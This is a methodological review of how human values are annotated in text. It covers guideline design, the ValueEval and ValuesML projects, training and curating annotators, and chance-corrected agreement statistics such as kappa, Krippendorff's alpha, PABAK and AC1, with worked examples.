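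$$h: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{G}), \qquad r: \mathcal{G} \to \mathcal{C}$$

The annotator performs $h$, choosing the guidelines in $\mathcal{G}$ that fit the text, without seeing the final categories $\mathcal{C}$. The researchers then apply $r$, a fixed table that assigns each guideline to a category. For example, the guideline "the speaker wants to protect their public image" describes face, a value that lies between power and security. Researchers can assign it to either category and change the assignment later without having anyone reread the texts.

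In this small trial, four annotators used 12 guidelines to judge whether sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. One pair labelled in the ordinary way and the other pair recorded guidelines. Both pairs labelled the same two batches of 100 sentences.

| | Ordinary pair | Guideline pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha for the category, first and second batch | 0.54 and 0.62 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
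| Alpha for the guidelines, first and second batch | Not recorded | 0.29 and 0.39 |
| Time per 100 sentences | About 60 minutes | About 150 minutes |

Recording guidelines took two and a half times as long as ordinary labelling and did not improve agreement about the category. It did show when annotators chose the same category under different guidelines. The two annotators who recorded guidelines chose different ones for 115 sentences, and in 66 of those cases both choices led to the same category. With ordinary labels, those 66 would have counted as agreement. When the two discussed their disagreements, they usually adopted one person's choice, but in 25 cases they settled on guidelines that differed from both.

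The ordinary pair of annotators reported relying more and more on their own criteria and consulting the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the rules by then, but their labels can't show whether they had.

Ruggeri and colleagues overstate their method when they claim that it ensures adherence to the guidelines by definition. An annotator can still decide by instinct and then look for a rule that fits. They raise this objection themselves against asking for the label and the rule together. Hiding the categories makes it harder to work backwards from a label, but anyone who reads 12 rules about opinions and facts could probably guess the categories. The trial also can't separate the effect of the method from differences between the two pairs of people. Because the method takes extra time, it seems most useful in a pilot, where a team can find out which rules people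 confuse before it labels the full dataset.

### Splitting a vague label into yes/no questions

The sales project's experts began with three kinds of selling point (performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, obligation and safety) and a fourth category for sentences with none. They then replaced these categories with nine narrower questions, three for each kind, such as whether a sentence mentions the need to comply with a law or standard. Rair and colleagues had five language models answer all nine questions for 4,699 sentences. The answers show how models apply the written criteria, and people might apply them differently.

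For each question, the researchers examined how the five models' votes divided on sentences where at least one model had answered yes. All five said yes in 44.9% of these sentences for perceived quality, but in only 20.1% for mandatory requirements, where another 38.2% split three to two either way. Rair and colleagues suggest that the question about mandatory requirements was underspecified, since a thing can be mandatory by law, by contract or in practice. The remedy is to rewrite that question and keep the clearer ones as they are.

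Rewriting doesn't help when a sentence belongs in two categories. A sentence saying that software runs ten times faster and feels intuitive fits both performance and user experience. Two annotators can answer all nine questions about it identically and still disagree when they have to choose one category. Of the sentences with any selling point, 44.6% fell into at least two categories. This count is generous, since one yes from one model was enough to assign a category, but the problem also showed up among people. When five experts gave each sentence in a sample a single category, they split most often between performance and user experience, the two categories that the models most often found together. A team has to allow several labels per sentence or state which category takes priority.

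The nine questions help locate a disagreement. A low alpha for "tradition" could have many causes, but if people disagree only on "Does the speaker defer to religious custom?", the team has a specific problem to fix. The study doesn't show that people agree more about narrow questions than about broad categories, because the experts did not answer the questions themselves.

### Fifty-four questions about each argument

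Kiesel and colleagues used yes/no questions on a much larger scale. Each of their 54 values belongs to one of 20 broader categories, which are Schwartz's 19 refined values plus objectivity. The researchers assign the categories from a table, so annotators never choose one. For example, if an annotator says yes to "have a good reputation", the researchers add the category "face".

The on-screen instructions are to imagine someone arguing for or against a conclusion and giving a particular premise. For every value, the annotator answers the same question: "If asked 'Why is that good?', might this be their justification?" A sentence such as "Because it is good to have wealth" appears below the question, along with examples of arguments that would match. The value names all begin with "be" or "have" so that they fit this sentence. The screen also shows explanations of unfamiliar terms, such as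 the "996 overtime system" in several arguments from China.

The question rephrases the definition of a value as something people ask in ordinary conversation. It also focuses annotators on the speaker's reasons rather than their own. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the instruction screen, which tells annotators to say yes if someone could give the justification, "even if you may disagree".

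The word "might" is the question's weak point. A supporter of a multi-party system might say that it is good to have equality, and might also say that it is good to have a safe country, so the literal answer is yes to both. An annotator who accepts only one either didn't think of the other or found it too far-fetched, and the instructions don't define how plausible an answer has to be.

According to the instructions, one to five values are typical, and anyone who selects more than ten should keep only the most fitting. This stops annotators from accepting every conceivable reason, but it also changes the task from finding possible justifications to choosing the best ones. Two people who consider the same eight values possible may submit different lists because one keeps all eight and the other cuts the list to five. In the American part of the dataset, which made up 95% of it, the published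 frequencies add up to just over four values per argument. That is within the typical range given in the instructions, but may be partly a result of annotators following them.

Each annotator saw the values in their own random order, which stayed the same for every argument. Any effect of position therefore varied between annotators, and each annotator could learn where to find a value. They used keyboard shortcuts and took 2 minutes and 40 seconds per argument on average, or about three seconds per question. That is enough time to reject "be neat and tidy" for an argument about economic sanctions, but not much time to work out an unstated reason.

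Three annotators labelled each of the 5,270 arguments, and alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, which led annotators to confuse some of them despite the descriptions. The annotators' comments support this explanation, since the list already covered most of the 48 values they proposed adding, such as "be fair" and "be humane".

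Homayounirad and colleagues interpret the same kind of data differently. They work with the individual answers from the extended dataset and regard disagreement about the values behind an argument as natural. They call an argument subjective if at least one annotator assigns it a different set of values from the others, which also includes disagreements caused by slips or confusion. The guidelines can't show which interpretation is right, because they neither say how to read disputed cases nor ask annotators for a personal reading. Kiesel and colleagues evidently wanted a single answer, since they merged the three sets of labels with a program called MACE, but their question allows several.

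The extension added 4,780 arguments, bringing the dataset to 9,324. Thirteen of the original 27 annotators labelled the new arguments using the same questions, and Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2024) report an overall alpha of 0.41. Most of the new arguments came from the same sources as before, but some came from Islamic religious texts and newspaper editorials. The question worked less well for these because their conclusions often refer to values, which confused some annotators. One argument opposes the conclusion "We should secretly give our help to the poor" because helping openly teaches others to do the same. An annotator who says yes to "be helpful" may be responding to the conclusion or to the reason for rejecting it. The researchers reviewed 727 arguments by hand, including all those from these two sources, and corrected the labels where necessary.

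Only 18 arguments in the extended dataset ended up with no value label. Arguments probably appeal to values more than most texts do, but the annotators had also read that an argument typically has at least one value, and they could record "none" only by answering no 54 times.

### One value, several values, passages or ratings

Yes/no questions are one of several formats. The table compares the formats using the argument in favour of social media, in which a comfortable life matters more than politeness. The ratings are invented.

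| Format | Likely answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one value | Comfortable life | Politeness |
| Yes or no for each value | Yes to comfortable life, no to politeness | The value the speaker gives up; which yes matters most when there are several |
| Highlight passages | "makes our lives much easier" for comfortable life; "less polite" for politeness | Which value the speaker ranks higher; values that no particular words express |
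| Rate each value from −1 to +1 | Comfortable life 0.9; politeness −0.3 | Which words led to the rating; whether a rating near zero means a weak value or an unsure annotator |

The answer for politeness in the second row is no because of the question Kiesel and colleagues chose. Nobody would defend social media by saying that it is good to be polite. A question about every value the speaker takes into account would capture politeness, but the answers would no longer show which side of the argument politeness supported.

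Asking annotators to choose one value per text is quick and makes them set priorities. It works badly when texts contain several values, as the sales documents did, because annotators who see the same values can still choose different ones. Asking a yes/no question about each value avoids this problem, but it takes longer and doesn't distinguish central values from marginal ones.

Highlighting helps the team check why an annotator chose a label. If an annotator highlights only the word "church" in the sentence about the bakery, a reviewer can see that they reacted to a keyword. In the sentence about the wedding, one annotator might highlight "in church" and another "because her parents expect it", which would explain why the first chose tradition and the second chose conformity. Highlighting works poorly for values that the text doesn't state. An annotator who finds universalism in the multi-party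 argument could only highlight the whole sentence, because none of its words are about equal opportunity.

Ratings can capture strength and direction. ValueNet, a dataset that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues compare with their own, contains ratings from −1 to +1 on Schwartz's ten values for about 21,000 short descriptions of social situations. But people use scales differently, so one annotator's 0.5 may be another's 0.8. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement among three annotators, who scored 1,000 texts for how subjective they were, to such differences. The annotators also rated their confidence in each score on a three-point scale, which helps to separate a text that is only slightly subjective from one that the annotator couldn't judge. Confidence ratings would also work for values, but with 19 values to rate, they would double the number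 of answers to 38 per text.

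## Choosing, training and correcting annotators

Annotators can apply the same guidelines differently, so a team has to decide whom to recruit, how to train them and how to handle disagreements. Most papers report little about these decisions, but the ValuesML project documents nearly every step. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the project to get labels for training software that detects values in the news. From May 2023 to April 2024, annotators in nine languages looked for Schwartz's 19 values in 2,354 news articles and 294 extracts from party manifestos, a total of 74,231 sentences.

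### Recruiting the experts

The centre recruited annotators through an open call and through researchers' contacts. Applicants needed research experience with human or cultural values and high proficiency in one of the languages. Scharfbillig and colleagues call the 66 annotators experts, but on the project's website they describe the whole team as "researchers, research assistants, and students", so some of the annotators probably had much less experience than others.

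Each language had its own group of annotators, ranging from four for Dutch to ten each for German and English. The paper gives an average of 41 texts per annotator, but this seems to come from dividing the number of texts by the number of annotators. Most texts had two annotators, so the true average must be nearer 80.

To save the experts' time, the leader of each language group picked out articles that seemed likely to express values. Earlier research suggested that only about a third of texts do. The project's agreement figures may therefore not apply to ordinary news, where annotators would more often have to decide that a text expresses no value.

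### Flashcards and a practice speech

In *Values in News and Political Manifestos*, training began with the annotation guide (Reitis-Münstermann, Schulze Brock and colleagues, 2024). The guide defines each value, gives examples and explains how to tell neighbouring values apart. For instance, one woman's fear of going out at night concerns personal security, while a threat to women as a group concerns societal security. The guide tells annotators not to label by keyword. It also warns them not to spend too long on one sentence, because complete agreement is unrealistic.

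Annotators then practised with flashcards. Each card showed a sentence with four possible answers, and the annotator had to choose the correct value and say whether the sentence presented it as attained or constrained. The cards had four levels of difficulty. At level 1, the sentences were fairly clear and few values were plausible. At level 4, several values could fit, and annotators learned to choose the one the sentence expressed most directly over any it might serve indirectly.

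The team took the flashcard sentences from English-language news and discussed the answers every two weeks. When they couldn't agree on an answer, they revised the card or dropped it. A flashcard needs a correct answer, but this meant that annotators practised on sentences with an agreed answer and then labelled real articles, which presumably contained many sentences without one.

In the last exercise, everyone labelled the same speech, Ursula von der Leyen's 2022 State of the Union address to the European Parliament, and discussed the results with their group. Comparing labels on the same text reveals personal habits. If one annotator marks twice as many passages as everyone else, the group's leader can raise it before that person starts on the real texts.

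The project had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much the flashcards or the speech helped.

### Turning hard cases into rules

Training continued throughout the project. Annotators brought difficult sentences to their language group's meetings, which took place every two weeks rather than weekly as the guide had planned. The group leaders entered the hardest cases in a shared spreadsheet and discussed them with the central team each week. When they agreed on a solution, they added it to the guidelines for all nine languages. If they could not agree, the centre's lead on values decided.

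Without these meetings, the German and Greek groups might have found different sensible answers to the same problem. The disadvantage was that the guidelines kept changing while people were using them, so someone who labelled an article in the first month had fewer rules than someone who labelled one in the last. Curators, the senior researchers who finalised the labels, could apply newer rules to older disagreements. But if two early annotators had agreed on a label that a later rule would have changed, the software accepted it unless a curator noticed.

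The team first calculated agreement about four months into the project and used the results to decide where annotators needed more training. Scharfbillig and colleagues report in a footnote that agreement within each language group stayed fairly stable throughout the project, so months of meetings and new rules don't seem to have raised it much. The initial training may already have achieved most of what training could, or the meetings may have prevented a decline as people got tired and forgot the rules.

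### Agreement before correction

Across all languages, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.546 for Schwartz's ten basic values and 0.486 for the 19 refined ones. Both are below 0.667, a commonly used minimum.

| Language | Annotators | Alpha, ten values | Alpha, 19 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 5 | 0.696 | 0.680 |
| French | 6 | 0.685 | 0.656 |
| Italian | 8 | 0.610 | 0.609 |
| Hebrew | 9 | 0.557 | 0.533 |
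| Bulgarian | 5 | 0.495 | 0.473 |
| Turkish | 9 | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Dutch | 4 | 0.411 | 0.380 |
| English | 10 | 0.409 | 0.371 |
| German | 10 | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| All | 66 | 0.546 | 0.486 |

Merging the 19 values into ten raised alpha by only 0.06. The merger would have removed most disagreements if annotators had mainly confused closely related values, such as personal and societal security, so many disagreements must have been between values from different parts of Schwartz's list. In one example from the paper, a text says that easier tests for bus drivers will provide more qualified drivers to get children to school. One annotator labelled this universalism and another labelled it societal security.

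Agreement differed widely between languages, and the differences are hard to explain. The English group had 238 flashcards in its own language but the second-lowest agreement for both sets of values, while the Greek group had no flashcards in Greek and the highest agreement. Working together may have helped some groups, because colleagues who see each other every day can develop shared habits that are not written in any guide. The paper's author list includes six contributors from one research centre in Athens, five from one university in Naples and four from one institute in Grenoble. They presumably labelled the Greek, Italian and French texts, the three languages with the highest agreement. The pattern is only rough, since three Bulgarian contributors also shared an institution and Bulgarian was not among those three languages. The groups also read different articles, some of which may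 have been easier to label.

All these figures leave out disagreement over whether a passage should be marked, because the team calculated alpha only from passages that both annotators had marked, with at least half of their words in common. The two annotators of the bus driver text chose passages of 15 and 29 words, and the shorter was part of the longer, so the pair just qualified. If one annotator had marked nothing there, the text would not have counted as a disagreement.

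An alpha of 0.546 doesn't show whether two experts would find the same values in an article, because it counts only the passages that both of them marked. In an invented example, two annotators each mark ten passages in an article. Four of these passages are the same, and the annotators choose the same value for three of the four. They agree on 75% of the passages that count towards alpha, but on only 19% of the 16 passages that at least one of them marked. The paper doesn't report how often only one annotator marked a passage.

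The figures also don't cover the 12% of texts, roughly 320, that had only one annotator. Under the guide, every text was supposed to have at least two, but the project lacked the resources.

### Adjudication by curators

Twenty-one curators, chosen for their extensive expertise in values research, turned the annotators' answers into final labels. If both annotators had marked the same words with the same value and the same attainment label, the software accepted their answer. If neither had marked a passage, it normally counted as expressing no value. A curator decided the remaining cases using the guidelines and earlier decisions. The curator could choose one annotator's label, change the boundaries of the passage or delete the label. Fifteen curators had also worked as annotators, and a different curator checked the texts they had labelled.

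It isn't entirely clear how curators treated sentences that expressed two values. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues advise them to keep both labels if both seem justified. Their example is a sentence that calls traditional honey production much better for the environment. The main value is the protection of nature, but a curator can also keep tradition. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a stricter practice, in which curators assigned several values only when they could not clearly separate them. Most sentences received one value or none.

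To compare languages, the team also translated the marked passages into English, searched for similar ones with different labels and asked the language leaders to review them together. This can show that one group applies a value more broadly than the others, which a curator working in a single language would not notice.

Scharfbillig and colleagues rightly stress that alpha measures agreement between the labels before curation, not in the finished dataset. The finished dataset has no agreement figure of its own, because that would require two curators to settle the same disagreements separately. Curators could see the annotators' labels while deciding, so they weren't giving an independent third reading. The researchers acknowledge that curators may have introduced their own bias by favouring consistent interpretations.

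Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) was a competition in which teams trained software on the finished labels. The label file has one line per sentence and doesn't record disagreement, so a sentence on which two annotators agreed looks the same as one where a curator overruled them both. The best system scored 0.39 for finding values on F1, a measure that penalises both missed values and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.63 for the protection of nature and zero for humility, one of the rarest values. When a system was given the value and only had to decide whether it was attained or constrained, the best score was 0.83. Inconsistent labels may partly explain the low score on finding values, but rare values and the limits of the software could also explain it.

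### Are experts better than laypeople?

ValuesML used scarce expert time for work that crowdworkers could have done more cheaply. Scharfbillig and colleagues estimate the experts' advantage at about 0.10 to 0.11 in alpha, citing an earlier study of posts on a Russian social network. That study had only three experts, alongside 304 crowdworkers, so the advantage may partly reflect who those three experts were. The advantage is also about a third of the gap between the Greek and German groups in ValuesML, whose members all counted as experts. In *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data* (2026), Milkova and Rudnev, who both worked on the earlier Russian study, treat expert labels as an uncertain benchmark, not as the truth.

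The ValuesML experts' alpha of 0.486 is close to the 0.49 that Kiesel and colleagues reported for crowdworkers, but this doesn't show that expertise makes no difference, because the two figures count different disagreements. The crowdworkers answered yes or no for every value, so their alpha includes disagreements about whether a value was present. The experts' alpha leaves these out, which probably makes it higher.

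Weber, Mangus and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct test in *Extracting Latent Moral Information from Text Narratives*. They asked students with different amounts of training to name the main moral foundation in political news articles.

| Students | Number | Training | Average alpha between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours seminars | 19 | Online course, then about 2.5 hours a week of meetings and homework | 0.14 |
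| Research assistants | 3 | One-hour online course, then weekly one-hour meetings | 0.10 |
| Other students | About 225 | One-hour online course | 0.11 |

Training made almost no difference, and Weber and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge doesn't substantially help with this kind of task. But agreement was close to chance in all three groups. A news article can quote a dozen people with different moral concerns, and perhaps no amount of training would get readers to agree on the main one. The study therefore doesn't rule out that training helps with an easier task, such as labelling a single sentence. Even the best-trained students were undergraduates taking a course, not experts in the ValuesML sense.

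Earlier studies of moral foundations had reported much higher agreement, often above 0.7 and sometimes perfect. Weber and colleagues suspect some teams achieved this by making their annotators less independent. In a typical project, a few people trained together for two or three months and discussed examples. ValuesML's meetings could have had a similar effect. Prescriptive guidelines are supposed to produce a shared interpretation, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But high agreement within such a group doesn't show that an outsider with the same written guide would choose the same labels. Researchers could test this by giving the guide to a few people who had never attended a meeting.

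Weber and colleagues then redesigned the task for a crowd. They shortened the training and asked for quick, intuitive reactions from 227 students and, later, 557 people recruited online. Agreement was acceptable this time, and they argue that a large crowd may also give more valid labels. The improvement is hard to interpret because so much changed at once. They also used new measures of agreement and gave the students 20 articles on which earlier annotators had agreed relatively well. The results suggest that a crowd can do a simpler task reasonably well, but not that it does so better than experts would, because no highly trained group tried the new task.

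Members of the same research group later had a crowd highlight passages that reflected a given moral foundation, and built a dictionary of moral words from those passages. This dictionary outperformed older ones whose words experts had chosen. But the crowd had read whole articles, while the experts had listed words out of context, so the improvement may be due more to the method than to the people.

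According to a news page from UC Santa Barbara, Weber thinks too much training can be counterproductive because it replaces intuition with conscious choice. The first experiment barely supports this, since the best-trained students agreed slightly more than the others. Still, if moral foundations are intuitions, as the theory holds, researchers have good reason to want ordinary readers' first reactions, even when those reactions differ.

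### Keeping labels true to a theory

The main argument for using experts is validity. Schwartz's values have technical definitions that can differ from everyday usage. Many people associate hedonism with excess, for example, but under the ValuesML guide, children enjoying a circus counts as hedonism. A layperson who doesn't give the circus that label may have understood the sentence but hasn't applied the researchers' concept. A dataset with thousands of such labels no longer measures what the theory describes.

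This is a good argument for training but a weaker one for recruiting researchers, because a layperson could learn what Schwartz means by hedonism from a few flashcards. The ValuesML annotators had research experience as well as a detailed guide, practice exercises and regular meetings, so the project can't separate the effects of each. Scharfbillig and colleagues recommend comparing the annotators' labels with laypeople's judgements. That comparison would be most useful if both groups received the same training.

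Another objection is that people who study a theory share its assumptions. Scharfbillig and colleagues checked their labels by looking at which values appeared together in a sentence. Several pairs fitted Schwartz's circle. Hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbours, appeared together more often than their overall frequencies would suggest, and hedonism and power much less often. But the annotators knew the circle, which is printed in their guide, and may have been inclined to see neighbouring values in the same sentence. Labels from laypeople who had never seen the circle would be a stronger test.

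The annotators also found a connection that the theory doesn't predict. The pair that appeared together most often, relative to its expected frequency, was hedonism and tradition, which are not neighbours in the theory. Scharfbillig and colleagues attribute this to texts about traditional festivals and national celebrations, where people enjoy themselves by keeping old customs.

There is also some evidence that the experts kept their own values out of their labels. A supplementary analysis found only weak and unsystematic links between annotators' personal priorities and what they marked, although 66 people spread over nine languages are too few to rule out smaller effects. The personal values of Epstein and colleagues' annotators did predict some of their labels, and training may explain the difference.

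Crowds also have shared assumptions. Weber and colleagues tried to match the American population, but of the 557 people who completed their online task, 69% were Democrats and 22% were Republicans. In the earlier experiments, politically similar students agreed with each other slightly more, so a crowd that leans one way may look more reliable than a balanced one.

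## Calculating agreement between annotators

How reliable a group of annotators looks also depends on the statistic a team calculates from their labels. The simplest is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. For $N$ items it is

$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the two labels for item $i$ match and 0 if they differ. The "o" stands for "observed".

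Two annotators who label items at random will still agree on some of them. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that this chance agreement depends on the number of labels and how often annotators use each one. Annotators who choose at random and use all labels equally often agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. With Schwartz's ten basic values, they would agree on only a tenth of the texts. Chance agreement is much higher when one label dominates. If two annotators each say no to 95% of sentences at random, they will both say no to 90.25% and both say yes to 0.25%. Their chance agreement is 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

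Chance-corrected statistics compare the observed agreement with $P_e$, the agreement expected by chance. Most have the form

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

The numerator is how much the annotators agreed beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. A negative result means that they agreed less than would be expected by chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

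### Kappa and alpha

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and uses each one's own habits:

$$P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which the first annotator gave label $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for the second.

Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators, provided that every item has the same number of labels, $n$. With three or more people, some may agree on an item while others don't, so the calculation uses pairs. If $n_{ik}$ annotators gave item $i$ the label $k$, then

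$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of all labels, from all annotators together, that are $k$. When two people say yes and one says no, for example, one of the three pairs agrees, and the item contributes 1/3 to the average.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio point out. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, while the other two pool the annotators' rates. Suppose one annotator says yes to 60 of 100 sentences and another says yes to 30, and they agree on 60 sentences. Cohen's kappa is 0.26 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.19. Cohen's is higher because annotators with such different rates would agree less often by chance. But if the guidelines are supposed to make annotators interchangeable, the difference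 in rates is part of the problem, and the lower figure reflects it better.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i-1}\sum_{a \neq b}\delta(v_{ia}, v_{ib}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{c,k} M_c M_k\,\delta(c,k)$$

In these formulas, $m_i$ is the number of labels on item $i$, $v_{ia}$ is the label annotator $a$ gave it, $M$ is the total number of labels, and $M_c$ is the number of times annotators used label $c$. The distance $\delta(c,k)$ measures how different labels $c$ and $k$ are. For plain categories, it is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ. $D_o$ is the average distance between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset, regardless of item.

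For plain categories with no missing labels, Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa give almost identical values. They differ slightly because alpha never pairs a label with itself when estimating chance agreement, which hardly matters in large datasets. Alpha is also more flexible, because items can have different numbers of labels and researchers can choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. Items with only one label don't count towards alpha, which excluded some ValuesML texts.

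| Statistic | Annotators | Basis for chance | Missing labels | Partial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Two | None | Drop the item | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each annotator's own label frequencies | Drop the item | Only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Same number for every item | Everyone's frequencies pooled | Not allowed | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number | Everyone's frequencies pooled | Allowed | Yes, through the distance |

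### A rare value and a common one

Most values are absent from most texts, and this strongly affects kappa and alpha. In this invented example, two annotators judge 100 sentences for a rare value, such as humility, and then for a common one, such as security.

| | Rare value | Common value |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 47 |
| Both say no | 92 | 47 |
| Only the first says yes | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second says yes | 3 | 3 |

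They agree on 94 sentences both times. For the rare value, each annotator says yes to 5% of the sentences, so

$$P_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} = \frac{0.035}{0.095} = 0.37$$

For the common value, each says yes to half of them, so

$$P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = \frac{0.44}{0.5} = 0.88$$

Fleiss' kappa gives the same results because the two annotators say yes equally often. For alpha, $D_o$ is 0.06 in both cases. The 200 labels for the rare value include 10 yeses and 190 noes, so $D_e = 2 \times 10 \times 190 / (200 \times 199) = 0.0955$ and alpha is 0.37. For the common value, $D_e$ is 0.5025 and alpha is 0.88.

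Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement on the rare value, and the annotators exceeded that by only 3.5 of a possible 9.5 percentage points. The low kappa is also consistent with the labels themselves. At least one annotator found the rare value in eight sentences, and they agreed on two of those. For the common value, they agreed on 47 of 53 such sentences.

### PABAK and AC1

Many researchers regard such a low kappa as a paradox and prefer a statistic that stays high. One of their arguments is that kappa overestimates agreement by chance. Its formula calculates chance agreement as if annotators guessed on every item, but they presumably guess only on the hard ones. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects in *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* that this estimate is disconnected from how people label.

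PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, ignores how often annotators use each label. It sets $P_e$ at $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{K P_o - 1}{K - 1}$$

With yes and no as the only labels, this is $2P_o - 1$, or 0.88 for both values in the example.

Gwet's own statistic, AC1, uses

$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is again the pooled share of label $k$. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this estimate of chance can never exceed 0.5. For yes/no labels, it equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of yeses. It is 0.095 for the rare value, so AC1 is $(0.94-0.095)/(1-0.095) = 0.93$. For the common value, AC1 is 0.88, the same as kappa.

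AC1 assumes that annotators toss a coin for some items and are certain about the rest. When yeses are rare, for example, each annotator might toss a coin for ten of 100 sentences and confidently say no to the other 90, which would produce about five yeses. If two annotators did this independently, at least one of them would be guessing on about 19 sentences, and they would agree by chance on half of those, or 9.5. AC1 therefore counts most of the shared noes as real agreement, while kappa attributes most of them to chance.

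Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that $2p(1-p)$ is actually the probability that two independent annotators disagree. So for a fixed percentage agreement, AC1 rises as a value becomes rarer, even though high agreement becomes easier to reach by chance. In their example, two annotators each say yes to 90% of items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

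The same thing happens with the rare value if the annotators never say yes to the same sentence, as in the last column below, where each of them says yes to five sentences.

| | Common value | Rare value | Rare value, no shared yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Kappa and alpha | 0.88 | 0.37 | −0.05 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Positive agreement | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0 |

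Positive agreement is the fraction of all yes labels that the other annotator shares. Anyone who used the labels in the last column to study humility would collect only sentences that one annotator had picked and the other had rejected. PABAK and AC1 would not reveal this disagreement.

*BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions in Bangla, is a real dataset that comes close to this case. Two annotators each approved 95% of the items they checked and agreed on 90.4%. Kappa was −0.011, PABAK 0.808 and AC1 0.894. The paper reports all three and declines to claim high agreement beyond chance. *RupeeBias* (2026), a study of bias in financial guidance from language models, had validators check its translations. Because they accepted nearly all of them, the paper reports PABAK without kappa and calls the agreement "almost perfect". That score can't show whether the validators rejected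 the same bad translations.

PABAK and AC1 do respond to a real problem. Equally careful annotators get a lower kappa for a rare value than for a common one, so it can be unfair to dismiss annotators because of a low kappa. In a simple model from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), each annotator knows the right answer but gives the wrong one at random 10% of the time. If half of the sentences express the value, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% do, the same formula gives 0.25.

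But the lower figure is still a useful sign that the labels are unreliable. In the second case, each annotator correctly says yes to 4.5% of the sentences and wrongly says yes to 9.5%, so about two thirds of their yes labels are wrong. Kappa is therefore a poor way to compare how carefully annotators labelled different values, but a reasonable guide to how far to trust the labels for a rare value. Ambiguous instructions can also lower agreement. *Exposía* (2026), a study of how people assess academic writing, traced some of its negative alphas to such instructions and others to criteria that rarely applied.

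How much agreement on "no" should count depends on what the annotators were doing. Menzner and Leidner contrast two cases. In one, an aircraft engineer works through a checklist of defects, and a blank box is a finding. In the other, people argue over whether a drawing shows a duck or a rabbit but all agree that it shows no other animal. Value annotation can resemble either case. An annotator who considers humility for every sentence and rejects it has provided information, but one who rejects dozens of values at three seconds each may not have thought about humility at all. For most studies of values, the combination of positive agreement, kappa or alpha, and the number of yeses is more informative than PABAK or AC1.

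### Several values per text

When annotators can assign several values to a text, they may agree on only some of them. One solution is to treat each value as a separate yes/no question. Another is to measure the distance between two annotators' sets of labels and use it in Krippendorff's alpha.

Three distances between two annotators' sets of values are common. Hamming distance is the share of values on the list that only one of the annotators assigned. Jaccard distance is one minus the overlap, where the overlap is the number of values both assigned divided by the number at least one assigned. MASI distance uses the same overlap but adds a penalty when the sets differ, which is smaller if one set contains the other. If one annotator chooses tradition and the other chooses tradition and conformity from a list of ten, the Hamming distance is 0.1, the Jaccard distance is 0.5 and the MASI distance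 is 0.67.

Hamming distance can make complete disagreement look slight when the list of values is long. One reader of the multi-party argument chose universalism, and another chose achievement and personal security. They had no value in common, so their Jaccard distance is 1. But on a list of 20 values, neither reader chose the other 17, so their Hamming distance is only 0.15. Correcting for chance with pooled frequencies, as alpha does, removes most of this apparent agreement, but correcting with AC1 or PABAK does not.

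Menzner and Leidner demonstrate this with an example in which three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences from news articles. It is tiny, and 20 of the types never came up, but it shows how the formulas behave.

| | Pooled frequencies | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 types | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Only the 11 types that annotators used | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

A related criticism is that researchers could raise PABAK by adding labels nobody needs. Gwet considers this criticism unfounded because he regards adding such labels as malpractice, which a better formula wouldn't fix. But a team can have good reasons for a long list. Kiesel and colleagues chose 54 values because they wanted broad coverage, and a high AC1 across all 54 could have come largely from values that rarely appeared.

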